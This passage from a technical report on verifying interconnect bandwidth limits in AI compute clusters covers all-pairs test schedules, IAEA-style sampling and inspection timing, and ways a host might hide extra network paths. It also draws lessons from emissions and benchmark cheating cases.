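Ten splits are enough to cover every pair of pods if every pod in one half sends to every pod in the other. Each split covers about 250,000 pairs. The inspector numbers the pods from 0 to 999 in binary, which takes ten digits. In the first split, the pods whose first digit is 0 exchange data with the pods whose first digit is 1. The second split uses the second digit, and so on. Any two pods' numbers differ in at least one digit, so at least one split puts them on opposite sides.

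The inspector has to fix the duration of the test and count the bytes that arrive. If the amount of data were fixed instead, the test would end only when the slowest transfer did, and a fast path would again go undetected. The inspector also has to count the bytes for each pair separately. An undeclared link at 13.1 MB/s would raise the total by only a fifth, which a host might blame on loose limiters. But in an 80-second split, each ordinary pair would exchange about 20 KB and the pair with the link about 1 GB.

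Ten splits of 80 seconds take 13 minutes, but they may be hard to run. Each pod must keep about 500 connections open, each carrying 250 bytes per second, less than one full-sized packet per second. Software already struggles with this many connections at normal speeds. When De Sensi and colleagues ran an all-to-all, in which every accelerator sends different data to every other, the test froze at 512 accelerators on Alps and at 1,024 on LUMI. The vendors' own benchmarks froze as well, and they attributed the failures to the number of active connections. Inspectors would probably need to write their own program and run the splits on smaller groups of pods.

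### Grouping machines by delay

Machines that are close together in a network respond to each other faster. On Alps, De Sensi and colleagues measured an average delay of 4.33 µs between accelerators on the same switch and 5.56 µs between accelerators in different parts of the network. On Leonardo the figures were 2.03 and 4.23 µs. An inspector can measure the delay between every pair of machines, group those with short delays, and compare the groups with the host's map. If two pods on opposite sides of the declared network respond to each other as fast as neighbours do, the host may have left out a cable between them.

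Other traffic can easily hide differences of a microsecond or two. On Leonardo, the slowest responses took up to 132 µs. *Cloud Collectives* (2021), which places machines in a ring so that neighbours are close together, sends 10,000 small probes between each pair and keeps the 10th percentile delay, because a probe that meets no other traffic shows the delay of the path itself. Where possible, the probes also bypass the operating system.

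Under a tight cap, this is no faster than a speed test. An Ethernet frame is at least 64 bytes, so 10,000 probes total 640 KB in each direction and take 5 seconds at 125 KB/s. The inspector could get by with 1,000 probes per pair, which would cut the time for 999 rounds from 85 minutes to about 9.

*Cloud Collectives* uses delay to estimate speed, because an ordinary internet connection gets slower as its delay rises. Between capped pods, the limiter sets the speed but barely delays a small probe, so a short delay does not imply a fast link.

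Li and colleagues found that delay did not reliably indicate bandwidth, even without a limiter. In an older server, the DGX-1, accelerators with a direct link responded in about 9 µs and the others took two to three times as long. Delay was therefore enough to identify direct links, but not to distinguish pairs with two links from pairs with one. Over the servers' ordinary internal bus, accelerators on the same switch got less bandwidth than distant ones. In the DGX-2, data sent between boards pass through two switches instead of one, but the difference in delay was barely detectable.

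### Inferring the structure from shared links

Two transfers that slow each other down must share a link. Researchers use this fact to reconstruct networks from measurements at the edges, a method called network tomography.

*TACCL* (2021) applied the idea to a single Azure server with eight accelerators and one network card, whose internal layout Microsoft had not fully documented. The virtual machine software incorrectly reported that all eight accelerators and the card were attached to the same CPU. The researchers timed signals between the network card and each CPU to find which CPU was closer. They then had pairs of accelerators copy data at the same time and noted which pairs slowed each other down. Finally, they looked for accelerators that slowed down when the network card was busy. From these results, they worked out how the parts were connected.

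Inspectors could use the same method to check whether the nodes in a pod share one limiter, by having all 16 send data out of the pod at once. If they share one, the total stays at 125 KB/s and each node gets a sixteenth of it. If every node still gets 125 KB/s, each has its own limiter, and the pod can send 2 MB/s, or 16 times the cap. Testing only one node per pod would not detect separate limiters.

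Mapping a whole cluster this way is much harder. *Efficient and reliable network tomography in heterogeneous networks using BitTorrent broadcasts* (2012) describes the traditional procedure, which saturates the path between two machines, starts a second transfer between two others, and checks whether the first slows down. This requires too many measurements to be feasible on large networks. For 1,000 pods, there are about 125 billion ways to choose two pairs, and testing them one at a time for 8 seconds each would take more than 30,000 years.

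The paper's alternative is to send a large file to all the machines with BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, and then group the machines with a clustering algorithm. In BitTorrent, machines fetch pieces of the file from many others at once and favour the ones that deliver fastest. Fast connections therefore carry more of the traffic, whereas in a ring they sit idle while the slow connection finishes. An inspector could use such a broadcast to look for fast groups of pods, then follow up with pair tests.

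All of these methods recover the logical layout, meaning which transfers share a bottleneck. Two different sets of cables can produce the same measurements, and a link that carries no test traffic doesn't affect the results.

### How communication libraries map the network

Communication libraries already do some mapping, which the inspector might hope to reuse. When a job starts, NCCL looks for connections between the accelerators, chooses the fastest type it finds and, as Hu and colleagues explain, sets up the rings and trees it will use for the rest of the job.

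The speeds in this map are mostly the hardware's rated speeds, not measurements. *Network Contention-Aware Dynamic Optimizer for Accelerator Collective Communication* (Bisht, Kosar and colleagues, 2026) reports that NCCL probes the network with messages of 8 bytes to 4 KB and infers the bandwidth from the type of hardware. Even if a limiter capped a 400 Gb/s card at 1 Mb/s, NCCL would probably still treat it as a 400 Gb/s connection. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) describes a similar system, which lists the hardware in each machine and looks up a standard speed for each type of link. The system also relies on node labels and on what the machines report when they join.

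Such maps can be wrong even when nobody intends to deceive. On LUMI, De Sensi and colleagues found that AMD's library, RCCL, estimated less bandwidth to one accelerator than to another with the same nominal speed. They suspect it counted the steps on the route but ignored the number of parallel routes. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that NCCL draws its map only once, at the start of a job, so a link that fails later stays on it. A link that the host connects later would be missing.

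#### Filters on what the library can use

A library can only report on the network interfaces (the ports that connect a machine to a network) that its settings allow it to use. According to *Environment Variables* in NVIDIA's NCCL manual, `NCCL_SOCKET_IFNAME` selects or excludes interfaces for ordinary internet traffic, and `NCCL_IB_HCA` does the same for RDMA cards. An administrator can put these settings in a system-wide file, so the inspector would not see them in the test command. RCCL also reads a file that the platform's setup tools generate, according to AMD's *Environment Variables*.

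RCCL has a check that might catch some omitted network cards. It compares how many network devices each process reports and flags a mismatch, according to AMD's *RCCL environment variables*. If every node omits the same card, the counts match and the check misses the omission.

Default settings can also send the test over the wrong network. *RCCL environment variables*, a set of notes for users of LUMI, warns that RCCL tries the slow management network unless the user names the high-speed interfaces. An inspector who forgets to do this could record a low speed and conclude that the cap was working, without having tested the fast network.

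On nodes with several network cards, NCCL also tends to connect matching cards, such as the first card in one node to the first in another. Many clusters attach each set of matching cards to its own switch, so this avoids slower routes. As a result, an ordinary test may never use the path from the first card in one node to the fourth in another. To cover those paths, the inspector has to name the cards and repeat the test for each combination.

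The operator of an InfiniBand network, a type common in AI clusters, can divide it into partitions whose members can only reach each other. By default, RCCL uses the first partition in each network card's list. Two nodes that can't connect in that partition may be able to connect in another, so the inspector needs to get the full list of partitions and run a test in each.

The inspector should therefore start from the list of physical ports on each node, test each port by name, and use the library's map only for comparison.

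### The other networks

A pod can exchange data over any network its nodes connect to, and the inter-pod cap applies to all of them together. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by nacicankaya on verifying how data centres use their chips, describes the usual networks besides the compute network. The storage network links the nodes to the file servers. The in-band management network carries users' requests and traffic from the software that assigns jobs. The out-of-band management network connects to a small separate controller in each server, which works even when the server is off.

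Some data centres keep their compute, storage and management networks physically separate, and others run several over the same switches. NVIDIA's standard building block for large clusters gives the compute network its own switches, but in some configurations the storage and in-band management networks share switches with each other. Separate networks are easier to check because each has fewer paths and the inspector can follow the cables. nacicankaya makes this point about taps, devices that copy passing traffic, but it applies to speed tests too. Where networks share a switch, the inspector should also try connections from one network to the other, such as from a storage port in one pod to a management port in another.

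A test on one network shows nothing about the others. An ordinary 1 Gb/s management link can carry 125 MB/s, almost ten times what the covert training run needs. Running the all-pairs schedule on four networks takes almost 9 hours if the inspector tests them in turn, but 2.2 hours if the tests run at the same time, which also lets the inspector add up the speeds. Four networks that each run at 1 Mb/s would pass separate tests, yet together they would let a pod send four times the agreed amount.

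The storage network needs a different kind of test. Nodes in different pods that can't reach each other directly on it may still exchange data through a file server, because one can write a file that the other reads. The inspector would have to time the whole route by writing 1 MB from the first pod and reading it from the second. This route is a likely weak point, since pods need fast access to storage to load their models.

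The out-of-band management network is the hardest to test from inside the cluster because it ends at the management controllers, and programs on a node's main processor generally can't access it directly. An all-reduce can't use it, so the inspector would have to plug a test machine into the management switch or trace the switch's cables by eye.

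## How many machines to test, and when

Testing every pair of pods in a 1,000-pod cluster takes more than two hours, and testing every node takes a day and a half. Few hosts would accept that every month. Inspectors could instead test a random sample of pods, on dates the host can't predict. Nuclear inspectors already work this way. They sample a plant's stock because measuring all of it would be expensive, slow and disruptive, according to *Statistics applied to safeguards*.

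The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to detect in time if a state diverts a "significant quantity" of material to weapons, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* recounts how an advisory group spent several years setting numbers for how much material is significant, how soon inspectors must notice a loss, how likely they must be to notice it, and how often they may raise a false alarm. An agreement on interconnect limits would need its own versions of these four numbers.

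### The sample-size formula

In its *Safeguards Technical Manual*, the IAEA (1982) gives a formula for the number of items to check:

n ≈ (1 − β^(1/d)) × (N − (d − 1)/2)

Here N is the number of items, d is the number the operator has tampered with, β is the chance the inspector will accept of missing all the tampered items, and n is the number to check.

The formula simplifies an exact calculation. If the inspector draws n of N items at random, the chance of missing the first bad item is 1 − n/N. If the first is missed, the chance of missing the second is 1 − n/(N − 1), and so on for all d bad items. Multiplying these terms gives the exact chance of missing every bad item. The formula replaces the denominators N, N − 1, N − 2 and so on with their average, N − (d − 1)/2, which makes the terms equal and the equation easy to solve for n.

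One of the manual's examples is a store of 360 containers of mixed uranium and plutonium powder, each with 0.375 kg of plutonium. The inspector wants a 95% chance of noticing that 8 kg is missing. An operator tampering with as few containers as possible would completely empty about 21 of them. The formula gives a sample of 46 containers, and a simpler version in the manual, without the (d − 1)/2 correction, gives 48.

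If 50 pods in a cluster of 1,000 violate the cap and β is 5%, then β^(1/50) is 0.9418 and the formula gives a sample of 0.0582 × 975.5 ≈ 56.7, which rounds up to 57 pods. The exact calculation also gives 57, since a sample of 57 pods has a 95.1% chance of including a violator and a sample of 56 has a 94.8% chance.

The IAEA's approximation is usually close to the exact sample size. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that it never exceeds the exact number by more than three samples in cases relevant to safeguards. Wendelberger (2022), in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, warns that approximations used in audits of nuclear material can also give too small a sample. An inspector can do the exact calculation on a laptop.

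The choice of d matters much more, because it defines how large a violation the inspector is looking for. In Scher and Thiergart's figures, Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B processed 16 million tokens per batch and each pod of 128 accelerators handled about 131,000 of them, which implies about 122 pods. If 122 pods are in violation, the inspector needs to test only 23 to have a 95% probability of finding at least one. Detecting a violation with the same probability takes 258 tests if it involves 10 pods and 950 if it involves one.

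The required sample also depends on the size of the site. Detecting 50 violating pods among 10,000 requires a sample of 581, ten times as many as before. However, a host cannot gain much by spreading its violation over several sites. The IAEA manual shows that if inspectors plan the sample for each group of items with the same β, the overall chance of missing a diversion stays at β, however the operator divides it. The manual's example compares three ways of diverting 1,500 kg of uranium from a fuel plant with seven groups of items. The inspector misses the diversion 4.3 to 4.9% of the time, against a design value of 5%. Applied to pods, this method means testing about 5.8% at every site.

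### Why a link is harder to find than a pod

The 95% is the chance that the sample includes at least one of the 50 pods. If the violation consists of 50 open limiters, one pod is enough to detect it, because each of these pods breaks the cap by itself. The inspector can show this by exchanging data between the pod and a machine that has no limiter.

A hidden path joins two pods, so either one may pass tests against 998 others and fail only against the pod at the other end. If the inspector tests the 57 sampled pods only against each other, they will find the path only when both ends are in the sample.

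Suppose that all 50 pods share one hidden network. The inspector needs to draw at least two of them. The chance of drawing none is 4.9% and the chance of drawing exactly one is 15.7%, which leaves a 79.4% chance of drawing two or more. If the 50 pods instead form 25 private pairs, the probability that any particular pair is in the sample is 57/1,000 × 56/999, or 0.32%, and the chance of drawing at least one complete pair is only 7.7%. The chance of drawing at least two pods from the same network is 44% for five networks of ten pods and 25% for ten networks of five. To have a 95% chance of drawing a complete private pair, the inspector would have to sample about 340 pods, a third of the cluster.

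IAEA planners assume that the diverter picks whichever arrangement is hardest to detect. A host that wants one large training run has less choice, because 25 private pairs would give it 25 groups of 256 accelerators that still have to communicate with each other through the limiters. Testing the sampled machines only against each other therefore works best against the violation that would help such a host most, which is privately connecting many machines into one group.

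The inspector can close the gap by testing each sampled pod against all 999 others. The tests then find a path if either end is in the sample, so the chance of detection returns to 95% however the 50 pods are arranged. The table compares the options, using one node per pod and a 1 MB test, which takes 8 seconds at a cap of 125 KB/s.

| What the inspector tests | Pairs tested | Time | Accelerator-hours | Finds one network of 50 | Finds 25 private pairs |
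|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 pods against each other | 1,596 | 7.6 minutes | 900 | 79% | 8% |
| 57 pods against all 1,000 | 55,347 | 2.2 hours | 31,500 | 95% | 95% |
| All pods against each other | 499,500 | 2.2 hours | 284,000 | 100% | 100% |

The accelerator-hour figures count every accelerator in a pod as idle while the pod is in a test. Sampling cuts accelerator-hours by a factor of nine compared with the full schedule, but it does not save any time, because each sampled pod must still test with 999 partners at a rate set by its own limiter. The other 943 pods are each busy for less than eight minutes. If the inspector stops each test after 0.8 seconds, the middle option takes 13 minutes plus set-up and uses about 3,100 accelerator-hours.

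#### Sampling neighbours

A cable between neighbouring racks is easier to hide than one across the building, so the inspector could sample whole rows. If the 1,000 pods stand in 100 rows of ten, testing all the pairs inside each of six rows covers 60 pods but only 270 pairs. If the 25 private pairs are in 25 different rows, the chance of finding at least one is 83%, compared with 8% for 60 pods picked individually.

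A host that expected the inspector to sample by row would put all 25 pairs in five rows, which cuts the chance of detection to 27%, or run its cables between rows. Sampling by row can therefore supplement testing against all pods with little extra work, but it cannot replace it. It works better if the host doesn't know in advance how the inspector will group the pods.

Some violations are too small for sampling to catch reliably. If only two pods share a hidden path, testing 57 pods against all the others finds it 11% of the time. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty. In *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021) worked through an invented but representative enrichment plant with 1,800 cylinders of uranium. With 137 measurements, the inspectors had an 11.2% chance of catching an operator who took one significant quantity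 in the way hardest to detect, with about 80% of it coming from a single cylinder of enriched uranium and the rest from the depleted stock.

### When the test itself can miss

The arithmetic so far assumes that a test always recognises a violating pod. Bevill and colleagues separate the chance that the sample includes a bad item from the chance that the measurement identifies it. For each possible number of bad items in the sample, they calculate the chance of missing every one. They then average these chances, weighted by how likely each number is, to get the overall chance that the inspection identifies no bad items.

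If a test detects a violating pod only half the time, a sample of 57 finds a violation 77% of the time instead of 95%. The inspector would have to test about twice as many pods to get back to 95%.

A more serious case is a hidden cable attached to only one of the 16 nodes in a pod. An inspector who tests one random node in such a pod has a 1 in 16 chance of choosing the right one. If the inspector does this in 57 pods, the chance of finding the violation falls to 16%, even if the test covers every node at the other end. Testing all 16 nodes in each of the 57 pods gives a 95% chance of testing a node with a hidden cable. Testing one node in each of 912 pods gives roughly the same chance, because about 46 of the 50 violating pods would be in the sample, each with a 1 in 16 chance of detection. Testing all 16 nodes in 57 pods is still much better, because the same number of node tests would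 otherwise be spread over almost the entire cluster.

The odds are the same, but the host loses the use of 57 pods instead of 912 during a long test.

Violations can also be small and widespread. A host could set every limiter in the cluster to twice the agreed cap, and a quick test with a pass mark of ten times the cap would miss it. The IAEA handles the equivalent problem by mixing methods. In Bevill and colleagues' example, inspectors check 14 of 700 cylinders of depleted uranium with a method accurate to 15%, another ten with one accurate to 10%, and five with one accurate to 0.5%. They use the rough checks to find a few emptied cylinders and the precise ones to find small amounts missing from many. An inspector of a cluster could similarly run the quick test on 57 pods and an 80-second test, which measures to within 10% of the cap, on five of them. The inspector can choose any five pods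 for the longer test if every limiter is set too high.

Accidental failures can trigger alarms even at an honest site. Under the "zero-acceptance" rule in the IAEA manual, a single bad item in the sample counts as detection. If five of the 1,000 limiters have failed by accident, a sample of 57 includes at least one of them 25% of the time, so monthly visits would produce about three alarms a year. The agreement therefore has to specify what happens after an alarm. The manual's options include checking every item in the group and letting the operator correct its records before another inspection soon afterwards. For a cluster, a reasonable next step would be to run the full all-pairs schedule the same day. This would help distinguish a failed limiter, which affects one pod's traffic with any uncapped machine, from a hidden path, which shows up only between particular pods.

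### What a visit costs the host

The tests between the 57 pods take less than eight minutes, but the inspector also has to set up connections and check the results. If the pods are out of service for an hour, the host loses 57 × 128 = 7,296 accelerator-hours, worth about $18,000 at an assumed price of $2.50 per accelerator-hour. The whole cluster of 128,000 accelerators provides that many accelerator-hours in about three and a half minutes. Twelve such visits a year would take less than 0.01% of its capacity.

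This is an upper estimate for the hour, because accelerators can keep working on requests they have already received. Testing the 57 pods against all the others uses up about four times as much computing time, or 15 minutes of the whole cluster's work, and the full schedule uses up 2.2 hours of it. None of these losses is large for an operator of this size, and the host could move most users' requests to other pods during a sampled test. Escorting inspectors and protecting confidential work may well cost more than the lost computing time.

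The host can't reduce that burden by sending equipment away for inspection. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposes verifying limits on training by inspecting individual chips, suggests that a wary host could ship the sampled servers to a neutral site. But a bandwidth test has to be done on site, because unplugging a server removes the connections being tested.

The same paper estimates that, with 10 million chips worldwide, its scheme would take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year to catch any training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days with 90% probability. At 1,000 chips per inspector per year, that is 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Bandwidth tests might need fewer people, since one test covers a whole pod. Ten million accelerators make up about 78 clusters of 1,000 pods each. If two inspectors spent three days at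 each cluster every month, the visits would occupy about 28 people full time, not counting travel or analysis.

### Choosing the dates

Under the chip-inspection scheme, each chip would save a fingerprint of the model in its memory at random moments, on average once every ten days. A chip has a 95% chance of saving at least one in 30 days, so an inspector who opens it at the end of June can find evidence of training in mid-June. Links don't keep a record like this, so a bandwidth test on 10 March shows only that the sampled pods were within the cap that day, and the host could connect a hidden network the next day.

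The paper also considers exempting some chips from monitoring if their connections are too limited for large-scale training. It treats confirming such a limit after the fact as out of scope.

Without a record of past use, the inspector has to be there while the path is in use, and the chance of that depends on the visit schedule. If visits take place on the first of every month, the host has about four weeks after each one to use the path undetected. One visit a month on a random day is better, but after a visit on 3 March, the host still knows that no other visit will come before 1 April.

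The inspector can avoid this by drawing lots every day, with a 1 in 30 chance of a visit. There are still about twelve visits a year, but the host can't use one visit to predict the next. The chance of at least one visit while a hidden path is in use is 64% if the path is used for 30 days and 95% if it is used for 90 days. If each visit tests 57 pods against all the others, the chance of finding the 90-day path is just under 95%. If the inspector tests the 57 only against each other and the host uses private pairs, the chance is 21%.

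A long violation spans several visits, so each visit can test fewer pods. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 50 violating pods over three visits, the inspector needs a fresh sample of only 20 pods per visit. But a single visit then finds the violation only about 65% of the time, so detection comes later on average. An agreement that has to stop a run in its first month would need the larger sample.

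A host might try to avoid detection by using fewer pods for longer. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* finds that using fewer chips for longer raises the chance of evasion by less than 5%, because the inspector gets more opportunities to sample each chip. The same holds for pods. If the inspector tests 20 pods each month, the chance of detection is 95.5% for 50 violating pods over three months and 95.3% for 25 over six months.

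### How much notice to give

These odds assume that the host leaves the hidden path in place when the inspectors arrive. That depends on how much warning the host gets and how long it needs to remove the path.

In seconds, a host can disable a switch port by remote command or move a limiter from its fast setting back to the slow one. Removing cables takes longer. If a technician needs five minutes to pull out and hide the cable at each pod, two people can clear 50 pods in about two hours. Taking out a hidden switch and its cables might take a day.

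Arms-control inspectors have usually given more warning than that:

| Arrangement | Notice |
|---|---|
| New START, the US–Russian treaty of 2010 on strategic nuclear weapons | At least 32 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | At least 12 hours before arrival, then up to 108 hours before they enter the site |
| IAEA Additional Protocol, access to a location | At least 24 hours, or 2 hours if inspectors are already at the site |
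| IAEA inspection of the machine halls in centrifuge enrichment plants | Entry within 2 hours of the request |

Those periods suit objects that are hard to move or that leave traces. An operator making weapons-grade uranium in an enrichment plant may have to rearrange the pipework, and can hardly put it back in two hours. Uranium also leaves particles that inspectors can find by wiping surfaces with a cloth, while unplugging a network cable leaves no comparable trace.

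If inspectors have to wait, even bulky equipment can be moved before they get in. In June 1991 Iraqi officials kept inspectors out of a military site near Baghdad for three days, and the uranium-enrichment equipment was gone when the inspectors entered. They found it a few days later on lorries leaving another site. A technician with a bag of cables would be much harder to spot than those lorries, which were carrying heavy magnets.

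The inspector can announce the visit before naming the pods to be tested. Under New START, inspectors named the base they wanted to see only after they had landed. An inspector of a cluster should likewise draw the sample at the last moment. If the host knew the 57 sampled pods a day ahead, it would have to disconnect only the violating pods among them, about three on average, instead of all 50 violating pods.

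Shorter notice helps only if the host needs time to hide the network. If the host can shut down the whole hidden network with one command, two hours' notice is enough. The disruption would hardly deter the host either. If clearing and restoring the network took five hours per visit, twelve visits a year would interrupt a training run for 60 hours, less than 1% of the time.

#### Random and challenge inspections

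Six of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, which one party can demand when it suspects another of cheating. These six include four of the five proposals that restrict bandwidth or latency. The record of the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that inspectors should not rely on challenge inspections. No state requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, probably in part because a request amounts to a public accusation. Inspections chosen by random draw don't accuse anyone, so they can happen every month.

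The IAEA has combined random visits with advance declarations at some plants that make reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium. The operator regularly records what it has received and produced in an electronic "mailbox", and can't change an entry afterwards. Inspectors visit on short notice and compare the plant with the latest entries. Each day, a cluster's host could file its map, its limiter settings and every planned use of the fast setting. If a test then found a limiter open at an undeclared time, the host couldn't claim that it had just been loading a model.

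The mailbox does not reveal a path that the host never declared and has already disconnected. A test in March is evidence about April only if a continuous record shows that nobody changed the network in between. Security cameras could supply part of that record, but they will not detect changes the host makes in software.

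## Could a host pass the test and keep a faster path?

Random dates and samples help only if the test gives an accurate reading on the day. A host can often prevent that, because a bandwidth test depends on the machines at both ends. If the host's machine sends data slowly, the reading is low, however much the link could carry. But the host can't inflate the reading if the inspector controls the receiving machine and its clock, because no software at the sending end can push 400 Gb/s through a link that carries 1 Mb/s.

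### What a fast or a slow reading proves

A reading far above the cap therefore proves that a fast path connected those two machines at that moment. The inspector still has to rule out innocent explanations before reporting a violation. The host's map may be wrong and both machines may be in the same pod, the data may have fitted within the limiter's burst allowance, or the host may have declared a use of the fast setting for that hour. The inspector can check these in minutes by confirming where the machines are, repeating the test with a larger buffer and reading the host's declarations.

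A slow reading shows only that this test did not reach a higher bandwidth with this software, between these machines, at this time.

Suppose that before a visit the inspector puts the chance of a hidden network at 10%, and that the sample would miss such a network 5% of the time. If every reading is slow, the chance that the network exists falls to about 0.6%. But if there is also a 50% chance that a host with a hidden network can keep it out of every test, the same result lowers the inspector's estimate only to 5.5%, and eleven more clean visits lower it only to 5.3%. The 10% and the 50% are invented, but the pattern holds for other values. More visits and larger samples reduce the risk of testing the wrong pods, but they don't help against a method of concealment that works every time.

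### Ruling out innocent causes

Slow readings are common in clusters that have no limiter. The table lists four causes, three of them from the measurements and simulations in earlier sections, and compares the speed each produces with a tight cap and a loose one.

| Cause | Speed | Multiple of a 1 Mb/s cap | Multiple of a 1 Gb/s cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other users' traffic (slowest transfer on Leonardo) | 216 Gb/s | 216,000 | 216 |
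| Faulty link, 88% below normal speed (simulated) | 48 Gb/s | 48,000 | 48 |
| Missing network plugin on Alps | 43 Gb/s | 43,000 | 43 |
| Test sent over a 1 Gb/s management network | 1 Gb/s | 1,000 | 1 |

None of these comes close to imitating a 1 Mb/s limiter. But under the 1 Gb/s cap that Lucid Computing recommends, a test that accidentally runs over the management network gives exactly the reading the inspector expects. A damaged cable could imitate either cap, because a link that keeps losing data spends much of its time resending it, and its speed can fall to almost any value.

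The inspector can distinguish these cases from a working limiter with a control run, which repeats the test on a path that should be fast. Medical laboratories similarly test a sample known to contain a virus alongside patients' samples. If the known sample comes back negative, they can't trust the other negatives.

In the easiest control run, the inspector pairs the node under test with another node in the same pod and keeps the program, buffer and network card the same. The 1 MB test, which takes 8 seconds across a working 1 Mb/s cap, should finish in well under a millisecond. Another run with an 8 GB buffer, which takes about 0.16 seconds at 50 GB/s, shows whether the card reaches line rate.

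This control is incomplete because its data takes a different route from the data in the real test. In a rack where fast internal links join all the accelerators, the communication library will normally use those links instead of the network card, so the inspector has to tell it to use the card. Even then, the first switch may send the data straight back, leaving the cables between that switch and the limiter untested.

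Opening the limiter gives a better control. The physical switch that Scher and Thiergart propose for loading models would also work for this. The inspector tests two pods with their limiters closed, then open, then closed again. The machines, cables and software stay the same, so if the readings are 1 Mb/s, nearly 400 Gb/s and 1 Mb/s again, the limiter is the obvious reason for the difference. The last run also confirms that the limiters have closed. The host gains very little from a short open period. In ten seconds at 400 Gb/s, a pod can send 500 GB, less than one set of gradients for Llama 3.1 405B.

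If the control run is slow, the test is void, and the inspector has to repeat it on another node. Some void results are normal. Azure set aside about 10% of the nodes in its new clusters as defective, so an inspector who tests one node in each of 57 pods might expect about six void results. Twenty would be very unlikely to occur by chance, and the agreement should let the inspector treat that many as grounds for a full examination, so that a host can't avoid a test by deliberately slowing the control runs.

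Control runs only catch accidental errors. If a host has working limiters on its declared network and a separate hidden network beside it, every control run will correctly come out fast and every test will correctly come out at the cap, but none of them will detect the hidden network.

### Equipment that recognises the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known case of a product that behaved differently under test. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016 had software that switched the emissions controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software's inputs included the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, which closely matched the official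 test procedure, according to the regulators' violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that Volkswagen told the regulators the cars had a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification.

Regulators' routine checks had not pointed to a problem. Researchers at West Virginia University found the evidence by testing cars on the road. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how they fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. Both were within the limit on the official test cycle in the laboratory. Transport & Environment's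 *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off* identifies them as a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat. The third car mostly stayed within the limit on the road but emitted about ten times the limit on hilly rural routes.

As controls, the researchers also scanned all three cars for fault codes beforehand, finding none, and compared the portable instrument with the laboratory's own equipment while one of the cars ran on rollers. One car emitted 19 to 90% more nitrogen oxides, and sometimes more than that, while it was burning soot out of its filter, but this innocent cause was far too small to explain a factor of 15. One of the two offending cars met the limit on flat stretches of motorway with the cruise control on, so a single short road test could easily have missed the problem.

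It then took more than two years to get an explanation. According to a timeline by the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), the tests ran from March to May 2013, the final report followed in May 2014, and Volkswagen's engineers admitted the software to California's regulator on 3 September 2015. In between, the company disputed the findings and carried out a voluntary recall that did not solve the problem, according to Transport & Environment. A host with a bad reading could similarly dispute the settings and instruments, and a covert 90-day training run would finish long before the dispute was resolved.

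Phone makers have cheated in the opposite direction, by making phones run faster when they detect a benchmark. UL (2018), which publishes the graphics benchmark 3DMark, tested Huawei phones with the public version of the app and an identical private version. The phones scored up to 47% higher on the public version because they recognised it by name. Frumusanu (2020), in *Mobile Benchmark Cheating*, became suspicious when an Oppo phone outperformed a sibling with a much more powerful chip. He tested it with an anonymised copy of another UL benchmark, PCMark, and found a gap of 30% in the overall score and up to 75% in some parts.

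The cause was a list of benchmark names in the phone's firmware. Frumusanu found nearly the same list in phones from several other brands, which pointed to their common chip supplier, MediaTek. Oppo seems not to have fully understood the mechanism. The list also named a corporate version of a graphics benchmark that only a small group, including journalists, used. An inspector who relies on a private copy of a test should assume the copy will eventually become known.

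Internet providers' equipment can sort traffic by its content. Researchers at Northeastern University developed Wehe, a phone app that replays recorded traffic from services such as video apps, then sends the same traffic again with its contents scrambled. If the scrambled copy arrives faster, the provider is slowing that service. By 2019 users had run about a million tests, and the researchers used them to identify 30 providers in seven countries that treated traffic differently according to its content. An ordinary speed test could have shown a fast connection in the same cases, because its traffic doesn't resemble video. The comparison with a cheating host is loose, since some of these providers openly sold plans that limited video quality and had no test to cheat on.

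In a cluster, the equivalent would be a limiter that holds test traffic to the cap and lets the host's own traffic through faster. The host would need altered software on every limiter involved and a reliable way to tell the two kinds of traffic apart. The standard benchmarks are public and their traffic is very regular, so they would probably be easier to recognise than an emissions test. An inspector could find the altered software by comparing it with the approved version. Any independent record would also show the host's own traffic exceeding the cap.

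A standard bandwidth test could not reveal such a limiter, but a single test that the limiter failed to recognise could expose it. The gap would also be much easier to see than the 30 or 47% gap on the phones, because the hidden speed has to be about 100 times the cap to be useful for Scher and Thiergart's covert run.

Inspectors are nevertheless in a weaker position than the emissions researchers were. The researchers could drive a car anywhere without involving Volkswagen, whereas every test of a cluster happens in the host's building, usually in front of the host's staff. A car also emits exhaust whether or not its maker cooperates, so an instrument at the tailpipe can measure its real emissions, but an inspector can't measure traffic on a link the host leaves idle. The closest equivalent to a road test is recording the host's own traffic while the cluster works.

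### Paths the test software never sees

A test program can only send data through the ports on its list, and some ports may be left off by accident. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype monitoring software covered one Ethernet card and the internal bus of each node, because their experiments used those channels. They point out that a complete monitor would have to cover every physical network card and the management networks. Their software was for monitoring, not for active tests, but a test program with the same list of ports would miss the same connections.

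To use a faster path deliberately, the host would need spare ports, cables and usually a switch. Ordinary 1 Gb/s office equipment is more than enough for Scher and Thiergart's covert run. A hidden network for 122 pods, the number in Meta's run, could consist of one cable per pod and three 48-port switches. That is much less equipment than a second compute network and much easier to mistake for ordinary office or management wiring.

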